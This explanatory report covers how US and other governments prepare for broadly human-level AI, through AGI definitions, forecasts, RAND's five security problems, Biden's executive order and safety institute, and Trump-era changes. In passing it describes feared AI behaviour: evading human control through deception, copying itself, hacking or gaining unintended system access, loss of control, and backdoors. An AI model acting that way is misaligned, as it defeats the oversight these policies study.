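# How national governments prepare for AI with broadly human-level abilities

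## What broadly human-level AI means and what a government can prepare

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, such as writing software, running a research project or planning a military operation. Experts disagree about where the line falls and about when, or whether, anyone will build such a system. Some governments have nevertheless begun to prepare by setting up testing bodies and committees, hiring specialists and negotiating with the few companies that build the most capable models. Unlike ordinary AI policy, which deals with systems already in use, this work requires officials to plan for abilities they have not yet seen and may misjudge.

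A stronger term, superintelligence, means AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling American agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they had written "artificial intelligence". For now the agencies' term keeps the existing legal meaning of AI, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter. It therefore covers quite ordinary software too. The order gave the president's science adviser until late November to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress could adopt.

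### Definitions and the plans they lead to

The most demanding definition of AGI in American policy comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains" and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. The commission attached this definition to a recommendation that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, to reach AGI first. When AGI is defined as a single, very high threshold, racing to reach it looks like the obvious plan. But a system that wrote malware better than any human and was mediocre at everything else would not meet the definition, so a government that tied its emergency plans to the commission's wording would have no plan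 for that malware.

Senator Mike Rounds's bill of July 2025, *S. 2604* (2025), set a lower bar. It defined AGI as systems with "the potential to" match or exceed human intelligence across *most* cognitive tasks, and it would have required a Pentagon committee to study how the armed forces could adopt such systems and how adversaries might use them. Congress enacted a closely similar provision that December, without the definition. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, calls for policy on systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that approach or achieve AGI. Because that standard moves with the technology, the committee can work without waiting for anyone to declare that AGI has arrived, but it has no test for determining when that happens.

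A third approach looks at what a system's abilities would lead to, instead of comparing the system with people. It came out of a forum of about 80 people from government, national security institutions, universities, industry and civil society, held in the US Capitol on 18 September 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' account of the forum, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), proposes thresholds that matter to security planners, based on whether a system can automate a significant part of research and development, work on its own for long periods, or contribute meaningfully to military decisions. Under this approach, the malware writer could trigger a response well before any system was good at everything. Participants expected such abilities to arrive unevenly and piecemeal, which is a good reason to use several thresholds instead of one.

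Governments can also start from concerns other than security. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, describes AGI as rivalling or exceeding people at virtually all the tasks of governing, from policy analysis to law enforcement. A government using that description would worry about surveillance and about officials who can no longer explain a decision, so its plans would include audit rules and human sign-off as well as cyber defence.

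### Capabilities and forecasts

People at the Capitol forum still described frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) as largely tools that depend on human direction, but measures governments took in 2026 suggest that this description was already becoming outdated. In June 2026 the American president ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, apparently in response to their cybersecurity risks. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), six companies then signed an accord with the White House on 29 September that includes internal controls to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. The inclusion of these controls suggests that the companies' models could already do such things. On many widely used benchmarks, systems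 had by 2025 gone from below human level to beyond world experts within a few years. This does not mean they can do most of an expert's job, and the forum's participants thought many benchmarks poorly suited to measuring the abilities that matter for policy.

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested in September 2025 that it could come within this decade. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in December 2024 that it was "perhaps 10 or 20 years" away. In a background paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Oliver Stephenson reports forecasts ranging from the next decade to later this century and beyond, and notes that some researchers think AGI may be impossible. The main finding of the workshop report *AI National Security Scenarios* is that governments must prepare for a full range of outcomes, including AGI or even superintelligence within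 five years.

These forecasts differ partly because forecasters define human-level AI differently, and those who set a lower bar give earlier dates. They also disagree about whether making today's kind of model larger will keep improving its abilities. Experts have tended to predict earlier dates as capabilities advanced, which is some evidence for the earlier dates. But the field has a long record of failed predictions, and it would be rash to base a policy on any single forecast.

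### What a government can do

Private companies build the frontier models, so a government first needs information from them. It can ask or require developers to report incidents and worrying behaviour through a secure channel. The Capitol forum leaned towards trusted exchange, reasoning that companies will say more if they do not fear an unclear or punitive response. But this approach lets companies withhold information that would embarrass them.

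In pre-deployment testing, examiners check a model for dangerous abilities before its developer releases it. This requires computing power, access to the model and people who know how to make it fail. It also requires a decision about what happens after a bad result, because a testing body with no power to delay a release can only advise.

Expert staff are therefore one of the tools a government needs, and probably the slowest to acquire. Jim Mitre, a former Pentagon official who directs work on global risks at the nonprofit research organisation RAND, illustrated the need for them in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He asked what the government would do if a company announced that its next model could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones.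 In a recording that accompanies the testimony, he argued that people in national security should be able to use the models themselves, with enough computing power to experiment, and should have plans ready in case control over a system fails or China pulls ahead unexpectedly.

Emergency plans of that sort specify who makes decisions, who talks to the company and which systems the government can switch off. Exercises show where the plan fails. RAND, for example, runs a "Day After AGI" series that simulates a meeting of senior American security officials. The Capitol forum also discussed a coordinating hub, modelled partly on the US National Counterterrorism Center, that would combine intelligence and planning from separate agencies without directing AI development.

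A government can pay for research on making models reliable, understanding their inner workings and keeping them under human control, or it can pay to build more capable models, as the China commission wanted. The Rounds bill listed purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees among the ways to finance adoption.

Economic policy deals with what happens to people whose work AI takes over, through unemployment insurance, retraining and perhaps changes to tax. The Capitol forum acknowledged economic risk, but none of the six policy options that came out of it concerns jobs or incomes. The omission is not very surprising for a meeting about national security, but a government could adopt all six options and still have nothing to offer people who lose their jobs to AI.

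Law supports all of these tools because it can turn a request to a company into a duty. It also depends more than the others on a good definition of AGI. An emergency plan can work with a loose definition, but a statute that puts obligations on developers must specify which systems it covers, and companies will test the wording.

### Five problems, and why they pull against each other

In February 2025, Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd published a paper that sorted the security implications of AGI into five problems. Mitre drew on it in his Senate testimony a month later.

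1. **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive military advantage. Mitre's example is a cyberattack good enough to disable the victim's ability to strike back in kind.
2. **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change the balance of power more gradually, by altering what makes an army or an economy strong. It might favour large numbers of weapons over precise ones, for instance, or forces that hide over forces that seek.
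3. **Empowered nonexperts.** A model could act as a "malicious mentor" that talks an untrained person through the making of a dangerous weapon. Knowing the steps is not the same as carrying them out, as Mitre concedes, but he thinks the practical barriers are falling too.
4. **Artificial entities.** A system might act with enough independence to count as an actor in world affairs. At the extreme lies loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it.
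5. **Instability.** The race itself might cause a war. What rivals *believe* about each other's progress could matter as much as the progress, so a false rumour of a breakthrough might be enough to provoke an attack.

The first two, wonder weapons and systemic shifts, already call for different priorities, and a government cannot commit all its resources to both. If wonder weapons are the main danger, being first matters most. For systemic shifts, Mitre cites the history of military innovation, which suggests that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it.

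The responses conflict even more sharply. In an interview published by RAND, Mitre gave two popular proposals as examples. A Manhattan Project for AGI makes sense if the aim is to keep America in the lead, but it might spur China to race as well, which would worsen the fifth problem. A moratorium until researchers are certain they can control the technology addresses the fourth problem, the rogue system, but risks letting a rival get ahead and perhaps turn the technology into a weapon. He concluded that a sensible strategy should not over-optimise for any single problem.

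Less dramatic choices involve the same conflict. Getting AI into the armed forces quickly helps with systemic shifts, but it also puts systems that nobody fully understands where decisions are made fast and with little human oversight. Limiting who may use a powerful model keeps it from nonexperts with bad intentions, but also shuts out hospitals and power companies that could have used it to find weaknesses in their own defences.

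Nobody has measured how strong these conflicts are, and the five problems come without probabilities. The list is more useful for spotting a lopsided strategy than for choosing a balanced one. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, is a later attempt at balance. It gives priority to avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course that takes, and recommends neither trying to win the race nor slowing it down. Its proposals include making the AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, though the adversary might see the second as a form of racing.

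### The no-regrets argument

A no-regrets measure is a step worth taking whether highly capable AI arrives soon, late or never. The Capitol forum built much of its case on this idea. It argued that forecasts are too unreliable to plan around, but that once systems become more autonomous and general, the risks could appear quickly, perhaps faster than a government can hire people or write a plan. It treated this uncertainty as a reason for governments to start now on preparations that are useful across a wide range of futures.

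Suppose a testing body takes two years to staff, at 10 million a year, and then costs 20 million a year to run. A cautious finance ministry would rather wait for a clear sign that AGI is coming, but suppose that sign appears only one year before AGI arrives.

| AGI arrives in | Start now: years of testing before arrival | Start now: spent by arrival | Wait for the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0 (opens as AGI arrives) | 20 million | Opens one year late |
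| 5 years | 3 | 80 million | Opens one year late |
| 20 years | 18 | 380 million | Opens one year late |

The last column is the same in every row because the warning is shorter than the time it takes to hire people, so waiting fails whether AGI is two years away or twenty. The date affects only how much it costs to start early. In the twenty-year case, the government pays 380 million before AGI appears. That spending is no-regrets if the testers meanwhile catch enough faults in ordinary models to be worth 20 million a year, but it is expensive insurance if they only prepare for AGI.

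A middle course is to keep a core team. Suppose it costs 4 million a year and could grow to full size in one year instead of two. The government could then wait for the sign and still open on time, having spent 76 million over nineteen years before the expansion began. This works only if the sign comes when expected, but the argument assumes that nobody can predict such things.

The label is therefore a little generous. Hiring testers or running an exercise nearly fits it, but a new government-wide hub fits less well, because it takes money and political attention and may prove badly designed and hard to change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, describes the wider problem as an "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed.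 The agreement at the forum also deserves some caution, because the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, co-hosted the event and helped pay for it, and people who think the subject is overblown are less likely to spend a day discussing it.

### Is AGI too vague or too distant to plan for?

Some critics reject the exercise altogether. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who takes the danger very seriously, called AGI a "serious, though ill-defined, concept" in ABC News' *Tech companies want to build artificial general intelligence*. He thought people twenty years earlier would have accepted the chatbots of 2024 as generally intelligent, and that the test had changed once machines could pass it. Altman, whose company has AGI as its stated mission, has called it "not a super useful term". If the people building AGI cannot define it, a government's plans for it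 may lack a specific target.

A separate objection is that AGI is far off. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in a 2025 essay that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or steam power. On this view, AI progresses more slowly than enthusiasts expect and society takes even longer to absorb it, which would give governments time to respond to problems as they appear. Focusing on AGI would then draw attention away from the harms of systems people already use.

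Defenders of planning answer the objection about vagueness fairly well by saying that governments can plan for specific abilities without deciding what counts as human-level AI. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, even allow that the threshold may be unknowable, and argue that increasingly advanced AI will transform economies and militaries whether or not anyone crosses it. But descriptions of abilities can also be vague, though less so. Until someone puts a number on "a significant part" of research and development, two agencies could look at the same model and disagree about whether it had passed the threshold.

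The reply to the objection that AGI is far off is that preparations take time, so governments have to start early. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) advises national security leaders, whether bullish or bearish about AI, to be ready to adapt their plans to events that could come this decade. The reasoning is that being unprepared for AGI is much harder to repair than preparing too soon, though this does not show that AGI is near. The argument is persuasive for cheap measures that take a long time to build. It is much weaker for costly ones, such as a crash programme or a moratorium, because acting too early or too late could do serious damage, and the decision therefore depends on forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

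## The Biden administration's safety institute and national security memorandum

President Biden's administration prepared for more capable AI mainly through two presidential documents. Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, covered civilian agencies and the companies that build large models. A national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 gave tasks to the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy. Between the two documents, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. Congress had not written any of this into law, so a new president could undo most of it alone. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, according to *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

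### What Executive Order 14110 required

The order mainly required companies to provide information. Its official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to. The term covered broadly trained, general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The models also had to perform well at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that they did. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if it had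 safeguards against these uses.

A definition based on abilities is hard to apply in advance, because nobody can be sure what a model can do until it is built. Until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions, companies therefore had to go by computing power. They had to report any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second also had to report the clusters' location and power. A cluster of that size would reach the 10²⁶ limit in just under twelve days at full capacity, or in about a month at a more realistic 40 percent. Such figures are convenient for regulators because companies can calculate them before training starts. But they measure the computation used to train a model rather than its abilities, so a dangerous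 model that was trained efficiently could stay below the limit.

Companies above the line had to describe their training plans, who held the finished model's weights (the parameters needed to copy it), and how they protected both against theft. They also had to hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. NIST was to write guidance for these tests, and until then companies had to report any results they already had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

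The administration drew its authority over companies from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. It used those powers lightly, requiring developers to tell the government about worrying test results and anything they had done in response, but not to get permission before releasing a model. A separate provision required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who rented computers to train large models.

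Most of the order assigns tasks to agencies. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines on secure development and red-teaming. The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories and maintains the nuclear arsenal, had the same time to plan tools for detecting whether a model could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. These tools had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities, meaning those of the next few models. This is as close as the order came to planning for AGI, and it did not require anyone to forecast capabilities further ahead.

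The Department of Homeland Security had to report on how AI might help people make weapons of mass destruction and recommend how the government should oversee models that could do this. The White House science office had to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, since a model's advice on building a pathogen is of little use to someone who cannot get the material. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require grant holders to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. This was one of the order's stronger measures because the government already controlled the grant money.

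### Setting up the US AI Safety Institute

The order gave NIST a lot of testing work but did not create an institute to do it. The Commerce Department announced one inside NIST days later, in November 2023. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic policy official, became its director in February 2024, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher known for his work on keeping AI systems under human control, became head of AI safety that April. Congress set aside up to 10 million dollars for the institute in the 2024 budget, much less than a leading company spends on training a single model.

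In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It and Britain's AISI used that access to conduct joint tests, publishing results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. The government thus had two sources of information about the same companies. The companies had to report their own testers' findings to the Commerce Secretary, and the agreements let federal staff examine the models themselves.

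### The memorandum, agency by agency

Biden's order had also told White House officials to draft a memorandum on AI and national security within 270 days. A White House fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), gives the memorandum's premise that advances at the frontier of AI would significantly affect national security and foreign policy "in the near future". The Executive Office of the President's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) supports this with a trend instead of a forecast date. It attributes recent progress to better algorithms, more efficient chips, growing investment and larger training datasets, none of which showed much sign of running out. It concludes that AI might "continue to become more powerful and general-purpose" and that agencies should reorganise with that in mind. The public text does not use the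 term AGI. A classified annex covers further matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

The memorandum made the US AI Safety Institute the government's primary point of contact for private developers. The institute had 180 days to seek early tests of at least two frontier models before their release, subject to the companies' cooperation. The tests were to examine whether a model could assist cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious acts by itself, or automate the building of other models with these abilities. The last ability comes close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement, but the memorandum covers only the building of dangerous models. If the institute or another agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would send the developer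 the finding and any recommendations. The memorandum has no provision for dealing with a developer that ignores them.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's agency for codes and electronic spying, had 120 days to develop a capacity for fast, classified tests of how far a model could help with offensive cyber operations. The institute's tests were unclassified. This division makes sense because a convincing test of a cyber weapon may draw on attack methods that the government wants to keep secret.

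The Department of Energy took charge of nuclear and radiological risks, which the memorandum explicitly excluded from the institute's remit. The department had 120 days to seek to build the capacity to test models for these risks, including a secure way to move companies' models into its facilities. Within 180 days, it had to complete its first evaluation of a frontier model, taking no more than 30 days after receiving the model. It was to test models as supplied and, where appropriate, after modifications that might reveal hidden abilities. It was later to set up a pilot facility for classified tests of chemical and biological risks, and to draw up a plan for such tests with the Department of Homeland Security and the institute.

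**Defense and the intelligence agencies.** The Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were to lead a working group on buying AI faster and from companies with little experience of government contracts. Defense also had to study whether the United States could develop and share military AI with allies. Intelligence officials were to identify the points in the AI supply chain that foreign actors could most plausibly disrupt. The White House said the memorandum made collecting intelligence on competitors' operations against the American AI industry a top-tier priority, and that agencies would give developers timely warnings to help them protect their inventions. The weights of a leading model were an obvious concern, because a thief would get most of the benefit of the training without paying for it.

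The memorandum required Defense, Homeland Security and the State Department to use all their legal powers to bring foreign specialists to the United States quickly. National security departments also had to revise their hiring rules, speed up security clearances where appropriate, and find training for existing staff. A committee of senior AI officials would set common priorities. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, said in a late 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, that the administration had hired "probably more than a thousand people" across many agencies in 2023 and 2024. This hiring may well be the most substantial thing the administration did, though a government-wide total does not show how many of those people could test a frontier model.

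Under the memorandum, the White House chief of staff's office was to coordinate faster permits for data centres, power lines, clean energy and fibre-optic cables. The task had no deadline and no target for new capacity, and it had to be consistent with the country's climate goals. Economic advisers also had 180 days to assess the strengths and weaknesses of the American AI industry, and the memorandum listed electricity as one subject they could cover.

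On the same day as the memorandum, the White House published a companion framework for agencies that use AI in national security. The memorandum required the framework to list prohibited uses and a second category of "high impact" uses that would need testing, human oversight and continued monitoring. Each agency would have a chief AI officer and a governance board, and would inventory its high-impact systems every year. However, an agency could waive the safeguards for critical missions, and the officials who decided on waivers would often be under pressure to deploy. The framework covered only the government's own use of AI, so it would have helped in a dispute over an intelligence agency's targeting software, but not if a private company lost control of a model.

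The memorandum provided no money, and carrying it out depended on what Congress appropriated. It put no one in charge of the whole effort below the president's national security adviser, who was to receive most of the reports. A group of chief AI officers, chaired by officials from the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, was to coordinate agencies' policies on using AI.

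### Deadlines that fell to the next president

Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October 2024, twelve days before the election and 88 days before his term ended. Counting from that date gives the following dates for some of the main tasks.

| Deadline | Date | Tasks due |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 23 November 2024 | Working group on buying AI |
| 45 days | 8 December 2024 | Coordination group of chief AI officers |
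| 90 days | 22 January 2025 | Talent committee, review of intelligence priorities |
| 120 days | 21 February 2025 | Testing capacity at the NSA and Energy |
| 180 days | 22 April 2025 | Institute's tests of two models and guidance for developers, Energy's first nuclear evaluation, departments' rules for their own use of AI |
| 270 days | 21 July 2025 | First annual reports to the president |

Only the first two dated tasks in the public text came due under Biden, and each was to set up a group. The 90-day tasks came due two days after his term ended. The 180-day tasks, including most of the institute's work, fell to the next administration, which had already revoked the order that the memorandum took many of its definitions from. That administration renamed the institute in June 2025.

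Agencies could finish tasks early, and the institute had published its tests of two models by December, but the timetable did not require anyone to have a working system of classified tests before the handover. Even if Biden had signed the draft when it was due, on 26 July 2024, the deadline for the 180-day tasks would have been 22 January 2025, after his term ended. He would have needed shorter deadlines or an earlier start. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that the memorandum had given the intelligence agencies "a lot of top cover and direction", but "then we were all out by January".

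### Ben Buchanan's case for urgency

Buchanan, a scholar of cyber operations, held the adviser's post from June 2023 until January 2025. About six weeks after leaving, he explained his thinking in an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. In the notes for the New York Times episode, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, Klein summarized what insiders had been telling him, which was that AGI would arrive within a couple of years, during Trump's term, and that the country was not ready.

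Buchanan was less definite about the date. He thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade, according to Timothy B. Lee's article *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* in the newsletter Understanding AI. Gary Marcus, whose longer forecast appeared in the previous section, quoted parts of the conversation in a critical response, *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*. He reports that the definition under discussion was "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do". This is a lower bar than the China commission's definition, which makes an early date easier to believe.

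His confidence came from scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance improves fairly predictably as developers use more computing power. He told ChinaTalk that he became convinced between 2018 and 2020, before ChatGPT came out. In his view, a 2020 paper by researchers who later founded Anthropic had put "real math" behind the idea. The finding does not by itself show that AGI is near, because a model can improve steadily on a researcher's measure and still lack some ability that a job requires.

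Buchanan's second concern was that the government had little part in developing AI. He described it as probably the first revolutionary technology since the railway to come almost entirely from private companies. The state paid for research on nuclear weapons and space flight even when contractors did the work, so officials knew what was coming and had some control over it. With AI, officials may learn about a new ability at the same time as the public unless companies tell them earlier. This explains much of the administration's approach, which used reports, voluntary tests and specialist hiring to recover knowledge that the government would once have had from funding the research.

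China was the third part of the argument. Legal Tech News' *Former White House Special Adviser* (2025) quotes Buchanan as saying there were security uses of AI that he wanted the United States "to have before China does, full stop". He had supported the export controls of October 2022, which restricted China's access to advanced chips. He told ChinaTalk that a lead in computing power only gives a country time, and that a country that wastes the time gets "zero points". He compared AI to the tank, which Britain and France invented during the First World War and Germany used to much greater effect at the start of the Second. The United States could likewise build the best models and still fall behind if its armed forces were slow to adopt them. This is close to Mitre's point about systemic shifts.

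Buchanan also worried about security at the companies and about abuse of AI by governments. According to Marcus, he criticised loose talk about AI work at San Francisco house parties, and warned that widespread, unchecked use of the technology could encroach on people's rights. He did not accept that safety rules must slow an industry down, and cited the early railways, which he thought had benefited from safety regulation. His worries about security and abuse call for different remedies, because tighter secrecy keeps a model away from foreign spies but makes it harder for outsiders to see what a company or an agency is doing with it.

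Marcus disagreed mainly about the date, seeing almost no chance of AGI within two or three years. He argued that problems such as unreliable reasoning and invented facts had gone without a principled solution for 25 years. He also suspected that companies with an interest in high valuations had persuaded officials who lacked the expertise to judge their claims. His evidence concerned the models of early 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which he considered a disappointment. His more lasting argument was that chip controls and heavy investment in infrastructure rested "almost entirely" on the assumption that AGI was near.

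Buchanan had a reasonable answer for the chip controls. He told ChinaTalk that the administration had justified them by the chips' existing uses, such as modelling nuclear weapons and breaking codes, and that they made sense without any belief in AGI. This no-regrets argument supports some level of control but does not settle how strict the controls should be. Each further restriction costs American firms sales and gives China more reason to build its own industry, and officials will accept these drawbacks more readily if they expect transformative AI within a few years. Buchanan himself wanted stricter controls sooner, so the forecast probably mattered more to the policy he preferred than to the one the government adopted.

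### Did he have a plan?

The title of Lee's article, *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, expresses a common complaint about the interview. If a former official believes that machines will soon do almost any cognitive task, listeners can fairly ask what the government should do about it. When Klein pressed Buchanan on this, Marcus reports, Buchanan asked for "intellectual humility" and said that a person could consistently expect transformative technology soon and still have no "14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. Marcus first took this as doubt about when the technology would arrive, but Klein later wrote to him to suggest that Buchanan had meant doubt about the right response. Klein's reading seems more natural, and it makes the complaint harder to dismiss.

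Buchanan was right that nobody could write a detailed programme for a technology whose abilities were still unknown. The memorandum did assign dozens of tasks to named agencies, most with deadlines, but nearly all the tasks were about finding things out or using AI better. The public text contains no emergency plan for a model that escapes its developer's control, and it does not specify what test result would lead the government to ask a company to delay a release. Officials could have prepared both without knowing when AGI would come.

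The order's provisions on jobs had the same weakness. Biden's economic advisers had 180 days to report on AI and the labour market. The Labor Secretary had to examine whether programmes such as unemployment insurance could support people who lost work to AI, and to suggest new laws if they could not. These were sensible first questions, but neither presidential document created a benefit that would start if office employment fell sharply.

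Buchanan later conceded part of this. When ChinaTalk's host asked how AI would change the way agencies are organised, he said the administration had raised the question and offered "the very beginnings of gestures of an answer". He added that the technology was not ready in 2023 and 2024. This defence is hard to reconcile with his case for urgency, because if the government must prepare before the abilities arrive, their absence in 2024 was a reason to start planning. Their absence may well have made it harder, though, to persuade a busy department to take part.

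### The missing national programme

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, objected in January 2025 that the United States had no national programme for AGI, while China already had research institutes devoted to general AI. This description was accurate, as the US government had no office or budget dedicated to AGI. The Department of Energy's planned experiment in training large models across separate computing sites and a pilot scheme to give university researchers access to computing power were useful, but too small to count as a national programme.

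Whether the absence was a mistake depends on what the programme would have been for. One possibility was a crash project to build AGI first, which the China commission recommended to Congress in November 2024. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that he would never advise a country to "bank its entire future on superintelligence", although he considered leadership in AI very important. The administration had good reasons not to start such a project, given the risk that it would speed up a race with China.

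A programme of defence and readiness would have been easier to justify. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) argued that people had come to equate "AI safety" with checking private firms' products, and that the United States and its partners needed a much broader defence agenda. The memorandum already went somewhat beyond product checks by including classified tests and work on supply chains. But it spread the work across many agencies, and the institute that knew the companies best had no military role and no power to compel anyone.

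The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, argues in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that a small team of analysts could have foreseen trends such as the growing demand for electricity, but that the government had neither the staff nor the mandate. The institute praises Trump's record in the same passage, so it is hardly a neutral judge of Biden's. Its criticism about the mandate is still fair. Biden's officials had noticed the electricity problem by October 2024, but no public part of the memorandum gave a permanent team the job of looking several years ahead.

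The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, makes the opposite criticism. Its report *The AGI Mythology* describes both the Biden and Trump administrations as a "chief enabler" of American companies in their race to AGI. On this view, a national programme would have made matters worse by committing the state to the companies' goal while people already affected by AI waited for protection. The description fits the memorandum's provisions on permits, investment and foreign talent, but it fits the 2023 order less well, since that order imposed reporting duties on the companies and contained long sections on workers and civil rights.

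Buchanan's views have since moved towards a larger role for the state. He told ChinaTalk that the intelligence agencies needed to change as much as they did at the start of the space age, when the United States built new agencies to run spy satellites and understand Soviet ones. He was not sure, though, that AI required a new agency. In an essay with Tantum Collins for Foreign Affairs, he called for a "grand bargain" between the technology companies and the government. The voluntary agreements of 2024 were a modest version of that idea, in which companies gave the institute early access to their models and received its test results.

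## The Trump administration's change of course in 2025

When President Trump took office, the federal government had two ways to learn about frontier models before the public did. Biden's executive order required developers to report on them, and OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily agreed to let federal staff test theirs. Trump ended the reporting requirement on 20 January 2025 but kept the testing agreements. Later that year, his administration renamed the testing body, published a plan for winning a race for dominance in AI, and started a large programme to use AI in science. It justified these measures mainly by citing competition, but some of them would also help a government deal with much more capable systems.

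### The repeal and what survived it

Three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The new order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave three presidential advisers 180 days to produce a plan for this. The same advisers had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. If an action hindered the new policy, the agency had to suspend, revise or rescind it, and grant whatever exemptions it could in the meantime. Guidance agencies had already published could therefore remain in place if the reviewers saw no conflict.

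| Biden's measure | What the Trump administration did |
|---|---|
| Reports from developers of large models | Ended the duty by revoking the order |
| Rules for agencies' own use and purchase of AI | Replaced them in 2025 with rules it considered less onerous |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Proposed a stricter version in July 2025 |
| US AI Safety Institute | Renamed it and changed its mission in June 2025 |
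| National security memorandum | Replaced it in June 2026 |

The end of the reports was the largest loss for readiness, and even some supporters of deregulation wanted them back. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that wanted AI to develop free of unnecessary regulation, wrote in its comments on the forthcoming plan that "with AGI in sight" the government should monitor frontier capabilities in real time. It proposed restoring the reporting requirement for models that significantly advance the state of the art, instead of those above Biden's computing-power threshold. That would cover efficiently trained models that fell below the threshold, but it would bring back the problem of judging a model's abilities before it exists.

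The January order does not mention Biden's national security memorandum. The Institute for Law & AI had pointed out before the inauguration that national security policy tends to carry over from one president to the next, and this memorandum formally remained in force until Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). But agencies can stop working on a memorandum while it is still formally in force, and the deadlines for the first classified tests all fell in the sixteen months between the January order and the rescission.

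The replacement keeps several of the old aims, including standard tests for AI systems, faster hiring and help for developers in protecting their models. It assigns the testing methods to the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and gives no role to the Commerce Department's testers, whom Biden had made the developers' main point of contact. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects a mission if a supplier changes its mind, but it could also delay a developer that urgently needs to shut down a misbehaving model.

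### From safety institute to standards centre

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that officials had "for far too long" used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The AI Safety Institute, however, had no power to regulate anyone. The America First Policy Institute, which is concerned about ideology in government, acknowledges that the centre has not worked on diversity initiatives.

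Much of the work stayed the same. CAISI remained inside NIST and kept the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests of their models. Lutnick also told it to compare American and foreign systems, search foreign models for backdoors (hidden ways of getting into or controlling a system), and oppose "burdensome" regulation abroad.

Lutnick also told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Biden's memorandum had also asked the testers to check whether a model could carry out malicious acts by itself or automate the building of other dangerous models. CAISI could still run such tests, since the three risks Lutnick named were only examples. But nobody can demonstrate a loss of control over a system that does not exist yet, so a body that waits for demonstrable risks will respond late to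 some of the problems AGI might bring.

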